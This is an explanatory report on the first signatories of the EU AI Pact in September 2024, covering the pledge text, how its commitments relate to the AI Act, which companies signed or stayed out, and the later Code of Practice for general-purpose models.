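# The first signatories of the EU AI Pact, September 2024

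## What was the AI Pact, and what happened in Brussels on 25 September 2024?

On 25 September 2024 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, gathered companies in Brussels to mark the first signatures of the AI Pact. The Pact is the Commission's voluntary scheme to help organisations prepare for the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence, before most of its duties take effect. More than a hundred companies had signed, according to the Commission's press release that day, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). They included multinational corporations and small European firms in fields such as IT, telecoms, banking, healthcare, cars and aeronautics.

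Each signatory pledged at least to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to map the systems that the law would probably treat as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among its staff. More than half also made optional pledges. The European Commission states on its page about the Pact that the pledges impose no legal obligations on participants. The Commission also used the press release to promote its industrial plans for AI, above all the AI Factories, an initiative it had announced two weeks earlier to provide data, talent and computing power to start-ups and industry.

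### The law and its timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Like product safety law, it sets stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. The Commission explained the scheme that day in a Q&A, which the website IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The Act bans a few uses, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. It permits high-risk systems under strict requirements. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main requirement is that people can tell they are talking to a machine or looking at artificial content. Most other AI, such as spam filters, carries no new obligations.

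Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its purpose. Some systems are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as some AI-based medical software, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because their intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas. The list includes tools that filter job applications, rate people's creditworthiness or help run the electricity supply. High-risk systems need sound data, activity logs, documentation and human oversight, and they must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market.

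The Act's duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that buys the tool is the deployer. Neither has to be European, because the Act covers any system on the EU market and any system whose use affects people in the EU. This gave American and Asian companies a reason to be interested in the Pact. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned use and 3% for most other violations.

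The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Providers must give information to the companies that build on the models and must have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act currently identifies by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. It also drafted the Pact's pledges and runs the Pact, so any maker of such models that signed was making pledges to the office that would later supervise it.

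These duties were to arrive in stages. In September 2024 the timetable was the one in Article 113 of the Act as first adopted, which is available in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024):

- 2 February 2025: the bans and the Act's general provisions, including a duty to ensure AI literacy
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose AI models, the governance structure and most of the penalties
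- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including those for the high-risk uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2027: the rules for high-risk systems that are part of already regulated products

Under Article 113, the AI Act's earliest provisions were still four months from applying when the Pact was signed, although the Commission's press release on the signing described some as "already fully applicable". The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were nearly two years away, and the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Commission meant the Pact to cover this interval. Recital 178, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, similarly encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the transition.

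### The two pillars

The Pact has two parts, which the Commission calls pillars. Pillar I is a network open to anyone with a stake in the matter, such as companies, non-profit organisations, academics and civil servants. The AI Office holds webinars for them on what the Act requires and learns where organisations are struggling. Members can also share their internal policies and practices. The European Commission's *AI Pact Events*, a list from March 2025, dates the first webinar to 30 May 2024. It covered risk management under the Act and the role of technical standards. The next was in November, two months after the signing.

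Pillar II consists of pledges for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. The Commission describes the pledges as "declarations of engagement", in which a company lists concrete actions, planned or already under way, with a timeline. Under the September 2024 pledge text, participants also agree to let the AI Office publish their commitments and to report on the results twelve months after publication (AI Office, 2024). Pillar II workshops are for signatories only. Joining the Pillar I network does not commit an organisation to anything, and it becomes a signatory only if it separately signs the pledges.

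Participating companies stood to gain mostly reputation and early guidance. The Commission offered help in understanding the Act and greater "visibility and credibility" for the safeguards that participants put in place, but no relief from the law. Morucci (2024), in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, pointed out that signatories and non-signatories alike would have to comply once the duties applied, though compliance might be easier for those who had started early.

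### From announcement to signature

The idea became public on 24 May 2023, sixteen months before the signing, when Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, met Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai in Brussels. Afterwards Breton announced that the two had agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable" and would work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact. According to the Euronews article *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023), ChatGPT had jolted the debate in Brussels, the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, and the finished law might need up to three years to apply in full. Breton told members of the Parliament that he wanted an interim rulebook with the "broad outlines" of the Act and mentioned labelling AI systems as one possibility, but he gave few other details.

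It is unclear how much Google had committed to. Relying on Breton's account, Liboreiro reported a joint undertaking, and Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The regulatory news service MLex summarised Breton's official statement more cautiously in *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), reporting only that Pichai had been asked to help form the pact. Liboreiro also reported that, on the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reuters the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but OpenAI became one of the pact's first signatories sixteen months later.

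The Commission formally began the process in November 2023 with a call for interest. It unveiled the call at the fourth European AI Alliance Assembly, according to *Access Alert* (2023), a note dated 22 November from the consultancy Access Partnership. The text of the call, the European Commission's *AI Pact*, gave a rough schedule. In the first half of 2024, the Commission would bring interested parties together to collect ideas for pledges. Once the EU had formally adopted the Act, the Commission would officially launch the Pact and invite "frontrunner" organisations to publish their first pledges. It promised these early participants a "first-mover advantage". More than 550 organisations of various sizes, sectors and countries responded.

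In May 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections, the Commission published further details of the Pact. According to the law firm Covington (2024), it urged organisations to apply critical parts of the coming Act early to curb misuse of AI before the vote. At that point there were still no pledges to sign.

*EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules struggles* (Bertuzzi, 2024), published by MLex on 8 July, reported that the Commission had planned workshops on a first draft for June and July but had postponed everything to the autumn, with no set timeline, because of more urgent matters. Two weeks later, on 22 July, the Commission published draft pledges. Privacy World (2024), a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gave the new timetable: comments until 21 August, then a consolidated draft, a workshop on 4 September and the first signatories by October.

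By now the scheme had grown beyond the AI developers Breton had spoken of. The draft had core commitments for everyone, plus one set of pledges for organisations that develop AI systems and another for those that only deploy them. Banks, insurers and manufacturers that buy their AI from others could therefore join Pillar II.

By 1 August, the day the Act entered into force, the number of interested companies had grown to about 700, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Kroet's *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*. The Commission had invited them to the September workshop to discuss a new draft with a wider range of commitments. Some were still waiting to see the result. Matteo Quattrocchi, head of EU AI policy at the IT company Cisco, said his firm was "supportive" and "looking into signing up". Jean-Marc Leclerc, head of EU policy at IBM, thought it "a good idea"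 to get companies to start building their compliance processes.

It is hard to confirm whether the workshop of 4 September went ahead as planned, because the Commission's list of past Pact events has no entry between the webinar of 30 May and the signing. Some consultation certainly took place, since the Commission states that it shared the AI Office's draft with the network and that the final version reflects the feedback.

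Breton was no longer in office when the companies signed. He had resigned with immediate effect on 16 September after a clash with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In his resignation letter he cited "questionable governance", according to DW's *French EU commissioner quits after clash with von der Leyen* (2024).

### The ceremony

There is little public information about the event. The Commission wrote that it "convened key industry stakeholders in Brussels to celebrate the first signatories", and its list of events calls the occasion an official ceremony. DNV (2024), a Norwegian assurance company that signed, also referred to a signing ceremony in Brussels. The Commission's press release gives no venue, programme or speakers and names no official or executive who attended, so it is unclear who represented the Commission after Breton's departure, and whether all the signatories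 sent someone or some signed remotely.

The companies' comments come from prepared statements. Kroet's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* quotes two of them. Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East, said the company was "proud to support the Pact's core priorities", and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said its values were "fundamentally aligned" with the aim of the AI Act. Klas Bendrik, DNV's chief digital and development officer, was more specific about the commercial motive. He said many companies were unsure about AI and its regulation and hesitated to use it, and he hoped the Pact would reduce their risk and let more of them start sooner. These statements do not show that any of the speakers attended the event in Brussels.

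In comments that Morucci reported, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI "offers many benefits to all of us, but it also carries risks", and he encouraged all companies to join. Several large technology companies had not. Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, quoted Regnier as saying that they were private companies and "entitled to make their own decisions". The Commission expected more companies to sign, and it left the pledges open for signature until the Act applied in full.

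### Interest and signatures

The Commission reported "over a hundred" signatories. Stieffatre gave the exact number as 115 in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, a report for the news agency Agence Europe. That is equal to about one-sixth of the roughly 700 organisations that had shown interest by August.

Some of the 700 may never have been candidates for signing, so the fraction does not show how many companies balked at the pledges. Answering the call for interest committed an organisation to nothing and brought it into the Pillar I network, which also admits academics, non-profits and public bodies, while the pledges were aimed at companies that provide or deploy AI. Kroet reported the 700 as companies, but the call had gone out to "organisations", and the spokesperson's figure came without a breakdown. The 115 signatories may not all have come from the 700 either.

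Companies also had little time to decide. The organisations that answered in November 2023 had no text to read, and the first public draft appeared only in late July 2024. The ceremony was three weeks after the date set for the workshop, and in that time a company had to read the final wording, choose among the optional pledges and get its management's approval. A large firm could easily miss that deadline even if it had no objection to the Pact.

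## What did a company promise when it signed?

Every signatory accepted the same three-page text, which the AI Office issued in September 2024. It contains three core commitments, which a company had to accept to join, and seventeen optional ones. Signatories agreed only "to make best efforts to meet or contribute to" these commitments, so a company could keep its promise even if it tried and failed, or if it only helped someone else succeed.

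### The core commitments

Each signatory undertook to:

- adopt an AI governance strategy, both to foster the use of AI in the organisation and to work towards future compliance with the AI Act
- map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk
- promote awareness and AI literacy among its staff and anyone else who handles AI systems on its behalf, taking into account their knowledge and training, the context of use and the people whom the systems affect

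The governance strategy is the loosest of these commitments. The AI Office set no minimum content, and one of the strategy's two stated purposes is to get the organisation to use more AI. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a compliance strategy as part of a documented quality management system, but a signatory could keep its pledge with much less. The mapping commitment only requires a company to take stock of its AI systems. If it finds a high-risk system among its products, it does not have to change the system or publish the finding.

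The literacy pledge closely follows Article 4 of the *EU AI Act*, but with a weaker verb. Signatories promised only to promote AI literacy, while Article 4 as first adopted required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The article began to apply on 2 February 2025, little more than four months after the ceremony, and from then the law required more of signatories than their pledge did. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and brought it closer to the pledge. Companies now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", according to the new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

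The European Commission's web page about the Pact gives a shorter and firmer version of the core pledges. It leaves out "best efforts" and "to the extent feasible", and it ends the literacy pledge with "ensuring ethical and responsible AI development", which is not in the text companies signed. The phrase also appeared in press coverage, such as heise online's *Preparing for AI Act*, a German news report on the signing.

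### The optional commitments

Ten of the optional commitments are for organisations that develop AI systems and seven are for organisations that deploy them. Like the other commitments, they require only best efforts, and they apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations" and "to the extent feasible". The table groups them by subject and lists the articles of the AI Act that they anticipate.

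| Subject | Developers | Deployers | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life; adopt policies to reduce risks | Map foreseeable risks to the fundamental rights of people the system may affect | Risk management (Art. 9); fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27) |
| Data | Develop policies for high-quality training, validation and testing data | – | Data governance (Art. 10) |
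| Logging | Build in logs that make a system's operation traceable | – | Record-keeping (Art. 12) |
| Instructions | Tell deployers how to use a system and what its limits and risks are | – | Information for deployers (Art. 13) |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Human oversight (Arts. 14 and 26) |
| Contact with AI | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Inform people who are dealing with AI | Transparency (Art. 50) |
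| AI-generated content | Make output detectable as artificial, for example with watermarks; give deployers the means to label content such as deepfakes; give them the means to label text on matters of public interest | Label content such as deepfakes; label text on matters of public interest | Transparency (Art. 50) |
| Decisions about people | – | Explain decisions that AI prepared, recommended or took, if they harm a person's health, safety or rights | Information and explanation (Arts. 26 and 86) |
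| Workplace | – | Inform affected workers and their representatives | Information for workers (Art. 26) |

The pledges on public-interest text make the same exception as Article 50. No label is necessary if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

Much of the list comes from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but only the oversight pledges mention such systems by name. Several others concern "relevant" AI systems. The AI Office did not define "relevant", so a company could largely decide which of its products those pledges covered.

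Some of the pledges go further than the AI Act. Article 27 requires an impact assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but any deployer could make the corresponding pledge. Article 50 makes the provider of a chatbot responsible for ensuring that people know they are talking to a machine, and the Pact invited deployers to ensure this too. Article 86 gives people a right to obtain an explanation of certain decisions, while a deployer that made the related pledge would offer one without being asked.

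A company that adopted every commitment that applied to it could still have had much left to do to comply with the Act. The pledges omit other duties of providers of high-risk systems, who must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15, draw up technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. The pledges also do not cover the Act's banned uses, although the bans were among the first rules to apply.

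### Joining, reporting and legal status

A company could sign the core commitments alone or add any optional ones it considered relevant, and it could add more later. A company with no high-risk system on the EU market could still sign, and its mapping would produce an empty list.

Companies whose place in the supply chain prevented them from meeting a commitment themselves could declare that they would "contribute" to it "to the best of their ability". For instance, a supplier of software components cannot supervise how a hospital uses the finished system, but it can design the components so that the hospital's staff can step in.

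The core pledges run from the day a company submits them until the relevant provisions of the Act apply. Read literally, the literacy pledge therefore expired on 2 February 2025. The mapping pledge lasts much longer, and was extended by sixteen months without companies signing again when the EU postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027.

Signatories let the AI Office publish their commitments and could choose to explain to the public "in general terms" how they would meet them. The text contains no template for the report due after twelve months and no provision for anyone to verify it. In *Conformitate timpurie și angajamente proactive*, a guide for a European confederation of data protection organisations, Wilhelm and Bellon (2024) advised companies to cover their actions, successes, difficulties and plans. The AI Office had received 105 reports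 by the time the European Commission marked the Pact's first year.

The pledges are not legally binding, so a company that misses its targets faces no legal sanction. Wilhelm and Bellon also pointed out that signatories get no presumption of conformity. The Act reserves that benefit for systems and models built to official European standards. Regulators presume that these comply unless there is evidence to the contrary. A signatory under investigation could show its Pact report as evidence of good faith, but the report would not shift the burden of proof.

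### The exclusion of general-purpose AI models

A footnote on the first page of the text limits what companies such as OpenAI and Google could promise by signing. According to the footnote, codes of practice would mostly deal with the requirements for general-purpose AI models, and these requirements "should not be included in the commitments" of participants.

ChatGPT is an AI system built on a model. Its developer could use the Pact to promise that users would know they were talking to a machine or that generated images would carry a watermark. But the Pact's list had no pledge to adopt a copyright policy for the underlying model or to assess whether the model could cause large-scale harm. A model developer that signed therefore committed to nothing specific about its models, even if it selected every optional pledge.

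A practical reason for leaving models out was that the AI Office was organising a separate code of practice for them. The European Commission's call for contributions (2024) listed the code's subjects as transparency, copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation and internal risk management. The companies signed the Pact seven weeks before the first draft of the code, written by independent experts, was published on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Putting the same subjects into the Pact would have risked two competing sets of promises. But leaving them out also meant that the Pact did not cover the part of the Act that most directly concerned the companies Breton had first wanted to involve.

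### An example: recruitment software

Suppose a firm with forty employees sells recruitment software to employers across the EU. Its main product reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The firm also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about vacancies, and a tool that converts CVs into a standard layout.

Under the core commitments, the firm would write a governance strategy, train its engineers and sales staff, and identify which of its products are likely to be high-risk. The ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The layout tool may not be. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, including one for narrow procedural tasks. The ranking tool would not qualify even if its maker called it a mere aid to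 recruiters, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Once the list is complete and the training is under way, the firm has kept its core pledges without changing how the ranking tool works.

The optional commitments concern the product itself. The firm could pledge to identify and reduce foreseeable harms, such as lower scores for applicants who took time off to raise children. It could also pledge to set quality rules for the old hiring records used to train the tool, log each ranking, warn employers about the scores' limits, and make it easy for recruiters to overrule the scores. For the chatbot, it could promise to tell applicants that they are not writing to a person. The pledges to explain decisions to applicants and to inform workers are meant for the employers that buy the software, but the firm could help employers fulfil them, for instance by adding a function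 that shows why a candidate received a low score.

The strict rules for employment systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amended Act. The company will then need a working risk management system, suitable data, automatic logs, instructions for employers and a design that allows human oversight. It will also have to test the tool's accuracy and security, compile technical documentation, assess the tool's conformity and register it in an EU database, none of which the Pact mentioned. If the company decides that the layout tool is exempt, it must still register it through a simplified procedure. Employers will have to assign a competent person to oversee the rankings and tell applicants that they are using such a system. The duty to disclose the chatbot took effect earlier,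 on 2 August 2026.

Cooley notes that, under the law, a high-risk product already on the market before the deadline does not have to meet the new obligations until its design changes significantly. A firm that regularly rebuilds its ranking method could not rely on this for long.

### Did the AI Office weaken the text?

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi described the pledges as "significantly diluted". That claim remains unchecked, because checking it would require comparing the final text line by line with the full draft of July 2024, and Privacy World's summary of the draft is too condensed for that.

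The summary shows that the three-part structure and the substance of the core commitments stayed the same. Privacy World, a law firm's paraphrase, omits the words "to the extent feasible" from the mapping pledge. This is weak evidence that the AI Office added them after the consultation, because the Commission's own summary of the final text omits them too. The number of commitments may even have grown, since Kroet reported in August that the new draft would have a broader scope, but a longer list could still contain weaker promises.

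The evidence suggests that the final scheme was looser than the Commission's earlier plans. In November 2023, Access Partnership described pledges that would set out specific actions within defined timeframes. In May 2024, according to Covington, companies were to give details of their actions and report on progress "on a regular basis". The final text requires only one report and sets no deadlines for individual actions. The Commission's web page still describes the pledges as containing concrete actions and a timeline, but a company could sign the September text without supplying either.

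### The case for soft wording

The AI Office had reasons to word the pledges cautiously. It wanted one text that would suit a telecoms group, a bank and a start-up with a handful of employees, and a small firm without a legal department would hesitate to guarantee results in public. It was also asking companies to prepare for requirements whose technical details did not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Mapping high-risk systems also involved guesswork, since the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for classifying them in June 2026,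 as the law firm CMS reported in *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines* (2026).

The commitments can be useful without being enforceable. In *EU AI Pact*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker considered them relevant to companies that had not signed, because they indicate how to comply with the Act.

The objection is that nobody can establish whether a company has broken such a promise. An outsider would have to show that the company could feasibly have done more, that the pledge was relevant to the product and that the company had not done its best. heise online also questioned the companies' motives, saying that companies often join self-regulation schemes to avoid stricter requirements and, above all, sanctions. That motive fits the Pact less well than most such schemes, because the AI Act was already law and signing exempted no one from it. The EU later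 postponed some of the strictest rules, but Cooley attributes the delay to missing standards and to concerns among industry and member states, not to the Pact.

Companies had reason to be cautious about data quality or risk management because standards were missing and they could not know what regulators would eventually accept. But in September 2024 they could have promised without qualification to tell customers that they were talking to a chatbot and to inform workers that AI was being used on them, even though the pact allowed them to promise only their best efforts. Small firms did not need the qualifiers on the optional pledges either, since they could sign the core alone.

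## Who signed first, and who stayed out?

The first list had 116 entries. The Greek technology site Infocom (2024) printed all of them on 25 September 2024, and Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gave the same total. Stieffatre counted 115, the total also given in The Asia Business Daily's *Apple and Meta Decline to Join EU 'AI Act Compliance Pact'*. The totals may differ because the German AI developer Aleph Alpha appears twice, under its own name and as "IPAI Aleph Alpha Research". But the Commission was still adding names, so the reporters may instead have looked at the list at different times.

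About two days after the ceremony, the list had grown from 116 entries to 125. *EU announces 100 signatories for AI Pact*, an article from IR-IA, a research institute on international security, reproduces the longer version. The nine additions include Docaposte, the digital arm of the French postal group La Poste, and Saidot, a Finnish seller of AI governance software. The Commission warned on its page that some signatories "may not appear immediately", and the list has no signing dates, so some of the nine may have signed before the ceremony. The version with 116 entries is the best available record of who signed first.

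### The companies on the list

The list gives the signatories' names but not their countries, sizes or sectors. Some of the small firms are hard to classify, so exact shares for each group would be unreliable, but the main groups are easy to recognise.

| Group | Examples from the first list |
|---|---|
| Large US technology companies | Adobe, Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Qualcomm, Salesforce |
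| Asian technology companies | Samsung (South Korea), NEC (Japan), Lenovo and Tuya (China), Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro (India) |
| European software and IT companies | SAP, Dassault Systèmes, OVHcloud, Sopra Steria |
| Telecoms | Deutsche Telekom, KPN, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, TIM, Vodafone |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Porsche, Scania, Airbus |
| Energy | EnBW, Iberdrola |
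| Specialist AI model developers | OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha |
| Small firms selling AI governance or compliance services | 2021.AI, AI & Partners, Credo AI, Trail ML |

Many signatories stood to earn money from the AI Act. Besides the small compliance firms, they included large consultancies such as Accenture and BearingPoint, and the testing and certification companies DEKRA and DNV. Their clients would need help with the new law, and signing early was useful advertising. The list is therefore a poor guide to how willing ordinary users of AI were to prepare early, though these companies' pledges may still have been sincere.

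Other signatories worked in areas that the Act regulates strictly. Beamery and Workday sell software for recruiting and managing staff, and Adecco is a staffing agency. Corsight AI sells facial recognition, and IDEMIA Public Security sells biometric identification systems. For companies like these, the promise to map high-risk systems had practical consequences. heise online singled out Palantir, the US data analysis company, as a controversial participant because the Act bans some kinds of surveillance. It added that security authorities and business partners had said in the spring that they did not expect the law to paralyse their core work.

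The signatories included two non-profits as well as companies. ITI is a technology centre in Valencia, and Smals runs IT for Belgian public bodies.

The European Commission named six sectors in its press release: IT, telecoms, healthcare, banking, automotive and aeronautics. All but banking are easy to find on the list, although some are represented by very few companies. Airbus is the only large aircraft maker, and Dedalus, which makes hospital software, is the clearest healthcare example. The list contains no recognisable bank. The nearest candidates are the payments company Mastercard, the financial technology firm Broadridge and the Norwegian insurer Gjensidige. The Commission may have meant financial services in general, or companies that supply banks. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo had joined by April 2025, when the European Commission's *AI-pakten*, a Swedish version of the Pact's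 web page, listed it. The Commission did not name energy as a sector, although two large power companies had signed.

### What signatories said about their pledges

OpenAI was unusually clear about what it had signed. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (OpenAI, 2024), the company said it had signed up to "the three core commitments" and reproduced them with the qualifier "to the extent feasible". It said it signed because the Pact's focus on AI literacy, adoption and governance "targets the right priorities" for spreading the benefits of AI widely. The update doesn't mention any optional pledges, including those on chatbots and watermarks that would have suited ChatGPT.

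Palo Alto Networks (2024), a US cybersecurity company, also listed only the core commitments. But it wrote that the Pact committed it to implementing the Act's requirements well ahead of the deadlines, which is much more than the core commitments require.

The computer maker Lenovo made the core commitments and also promised measures to ensure the quality of its training data, clear labels on AI-generated content, and notices telling users when they are interacting with AI. These additional promises correspond to optional pledges in the AI Office's text. Lenovo presented them as part of a wider programme that already included an internal committee on responsible AI and commitments to the Canadian government and UNESCO, so it is difficult to tell how much the Pact added.

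Most other statements were about trust and reputation. Eric Loeb, Salesforce's head of government affairs, said signing would reinforce the company's commitment to "the highest standards of trust, transparency, and accountability", according to Capacity's *Tech giants join 100+ companies signing voluntary EU AI Pact* (2024). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, likewise described its signature as one of several ways of building trust in AI, in a summary of an article by its employee Sara Duffer, though the list of signatories names a different part of the group, Amazon Europe Core. Beamery's chief executive, Abakar Saidov, said the Pact let his company embrace the Act's principles "ahead of schedule". Beamery also cited an updated public explanation of how its AI works, which it had issued that month.

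IBM's head of EU policy had said in August that early compliance work was a good idea. heise online named Google, Microsoft, Samsung and Palantir among the participants but did not report their reasons for joining.

### Who took the additional commitments?

More than half of the first signatories made additional commitments, according to the Commission's press release. On a list of 115 companies, that means at least 58. The Commission gave human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of content such as deepfakes as examples, but it did not report how many companies chose each one. A company that added one optional pledge would have counted towards the total just as one that took all of them did.

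The AI Office could have published the details, because every signatory had consented to this in the pledge text. But the public list contained only names in September 2024, and the European Commission's page still listed only names in July 2026. A later page on what the Commission considers the Pact's achievements also gives only an overall figure of more than 50%.

As a result, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose. Lenovo's customers can hold it to its promise to label AI-generated content, but the list doesn't show whether Google made the same promise. This weakens the Pact's main incentive, since a company that made every pledge is listed the same way on the Commission's page as one that made the minimum.

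### The absentees and their reasons

The best-known companies missing from the list were Apple, Meta, the French model developer Mistral, the US model developer Anthropic, and the social media platforms X and TikTok. The chipmaker Nvidia and the music service Spotify were missing too. All were still absent in July 2026.

Only Meta gave a public reason at the time. On 24 September, the day before the announcement, a spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the company welcomed harmonised EU rules and was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time". Meta did not rule out joining later. The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* included a longer version of the statement, in which the spokesperson added that people should not lose sight of AI's potential to foster European innovation, or the EU would miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

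Taken literally, this is a weak reason for not signing. The core commitments are to adopt a governance strategy, list high-risk systems and train staff, and a company working to comply with the AI Act needs to do all three anyway. Meta may have wanted to avoid the extra reporting, or the publicity if it fell short, but it did not say so.

Meta was also in open conflict with European regulators. It had paused the European launch of its AI assistant that year after the Irish data protection authority intervened over Meta's use of people's data to train its models. Capacity reported that Meta had recently joined Ericsson, Spotify and SAP in calling for clearer rules on the use of data and warning of Europe falling behind the United States and China. This dispute may have made Meta less inclined to join a Commission initiative, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because SAP supported the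 same appeal and still signed the Pact. OpenAI also signed, despite Altman's earlier warning that it might leave Europe.

Apple had not explained its absence when AppleInsider covered the signing, and reports from that week contain no explanation from Anthropic, Mistral, TikTok or X. Bustamante attributed the absence of X, Meta and Apple to scepticism about the EU's AI laws, but quoted none of them. Her article is also unreliable on what signing involved, since it says signatories would have to prohibit certain biometric systems and respect copyright rules for training data, and neither requirement is in the pledges. ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact*, relaying a TechCrunch report, noted that Mistral had been a fierce critic of the Act, which makes its absence less surprising but does not establish a motive.

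Some coverage made the absences sound more deliberate than the evidence supports. The Independent wrote that Apple and Meta had "rejected" the Pact, although Meta had left open whether it would join and Apple had said nothing. A company may not have signed because it had not finished its internal approvals in the three weeks available, or because nobody there considered the Pact worth the effort.

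The Asia Business Daily wrote that companies that stayed out might face stricter scrutiny from the Commission once the Act applied in full. The pledge text does not provide for this.

### Did model developers have too little to sign?

The pledges excluded the Act's requirements for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and Mistral, whose main business was building such models, may have stayed out because they found little in the Pact that concerned them.

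OpenAI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha were also known mainly for their models, yet all three signed, which counts against that explanation. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mostly to businesses, and Aleph Alpha were far smaller than Google or Microsoft, so a lack of staff for regulatory work does not neatly separate the signatories from the absentees either.

The premise is also doubtful, because Anthropic and Mistral did more than build models. By September 2024 both offered chatbots in Europe, Claude and Le Chat, to which several of the optional pledges could apply. The core commitments on governance and literacy were open to any company with staff who work with AI. The explanation also doesn't apply to Apple, Meta, TikTok or X, which run large consumer services and use AI throughout them.

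A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. The exclusion may have made signing less worthwhile, so that some model developers signed only the minimum and others did not sign. OpenAI's choice of the three core commitments is consistent with this explanation. The public list does not show whether Cohere and Aleph Alpha made the same choice.

### The same companies and the 2025 Code of Practice

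The Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers the rules left out of the Pact, on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security matters only to developers of the most advanced models. Like the Pact, the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to find their own way of doing so. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

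In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had taken over X in March 2025, had signed only the safety and security chapter. The table compares the code's signatories with the companies absent from the Pact.

| Absent from the Pact | Stated reason in September 2024 | Code of Practice, September 2026 |
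|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None reported | Signed |
| Mistral | None reported | Signed |
| X | None reported | Its parent xAI signed one chapter |
| Meta | Focusing on compliance with the Act | Declined |
| Apple | None given | Not on the list |
| TikTok | None reported | Not on the list |

Anthropic and Mistral stayed out of the Pact but later signed the code, which was more demanding, so a company's absence from the Pact was a poor predictor of what it would do about the code. The most likely explanation is that the code covered their main products and offered them something in return. Their signatures also make it harder to interpret their absence from the Pact as a refusal to cooperate with the Commission.

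Meta is the only one of the six known to have explicitly rejected the code. It cited legal uncertainties for model developers, according to CADE's *Google to sign EU’s AI Code of Practice*. This objection was more definite than the one it had given to the Pact. Other companies signed despite reservations, including Google, whose Kent Walker warned that parts of the AI Act could slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

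Signing the Pact was a better predictor of signing the code, at least among the prominent model developers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha were among the Pact's first signatories, and all seven signed the code. OpenAI announced its decision the day after the code's publication. Adobe and Samsung also develop AI models and signed the Pact, but neither is listed as a signatory of the code. They may not consider themselves providers of general-purpose models under the Act, in which case the code would not concern them.

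Membership of the code has also changed. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight little-known organisations had disappeared from the page and AI Studio Delta had been added. The page gives no reason for the removals. All the large developers that had signed by April were still listed.

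## How did the list grow, and what did the signatories do?

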